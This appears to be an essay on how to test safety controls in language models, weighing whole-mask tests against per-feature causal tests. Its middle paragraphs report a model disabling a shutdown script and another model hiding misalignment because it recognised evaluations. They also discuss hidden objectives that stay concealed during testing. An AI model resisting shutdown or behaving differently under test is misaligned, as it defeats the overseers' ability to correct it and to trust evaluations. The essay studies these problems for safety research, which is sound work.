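There is a good argument for skipping most causal tests of individual features. A control is meant to change what the model does, so an engineer can build it from whatever hints are available and test the result on held-out cases. If a mask stops dangerous answers and leaves useful ones alone, it hardly matters whether the labels that suggested its features were true. Testing the finished mask on 1,600 prompts takes 1,600 runs, compared with 160,000 for testing 100 features separately. Testing the whole mask also measures the features' combined effect, including backups and side effects that single ablations miss.

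Google DeepMind's interpretability team defended this general approach when it described its new strategy in December 2025. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and judging methods by their results on a concrete task. It considers evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour such as blackmail stronger than evidence that a feature has a causal role and a plausible description. It also doubts that causal tests of a model's parts can give clear answers, because models compensate for damage.

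In one of its investigations, simple methods were enough, and the researchers did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

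Under the decision rule, testing the finished control should nearly always come first, because it takes few resources and a failure would certainly change the decision. The test is less reliable when the cases that matter are rare or the model behaves differently under test.

The same arithmetic applies to rare cases as to missed features. If a control passes 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Establishing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to ordinary traffic, not to prompts an attacker chooses deliberately.

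Concealment is a deeper problem for behavioural tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that these tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias is within certain limits. They argue that the tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same record as a model without one.

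Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would pass every test, the chance is still 5% after a thousand passes. If it would independently have a 1% chance of failing each test, 300 passes reduce the chance to about 0.3%. So the disagreement is largely about whether a model that conceals something would make occasional mistakes, and passing the tests can't resolve that question.

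DeepMind's own leading example supports Seth and Sankarapu here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The earlier test results had been wrong, and revealing this took a change to the model's internals. But the researchers didn't need a detailed causal account of the model. They steered it with a direction made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, then measured its behaviour again. SAE features worked no better than this direction.

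Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers support some claims with three kinds of evidence: a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Independent verifiers would set the minimum standards in advance and reproduce the results within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100 processor. They admit that interpretability is not mature enough to support these claims on its own, and that all three results could be reproducible and still describe the wrong mechanism. If the approach fails in trials, they think regulators should ask developers to prove less rather than accept weak proof.

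Rare cases are a problem for causal tests too. Ablating a feature on prompts where the behaviour never occurs will show no effect, even if that feature would cause the behaviour on other prompts. The engineer first has to produce the behaviour, by steering the model as Anthropic did or by training a copy to have it. The engineer can then test the finished control on that behaviour too, and needs to test individual features only if the control fails or if the edit would be too hard to reverse.
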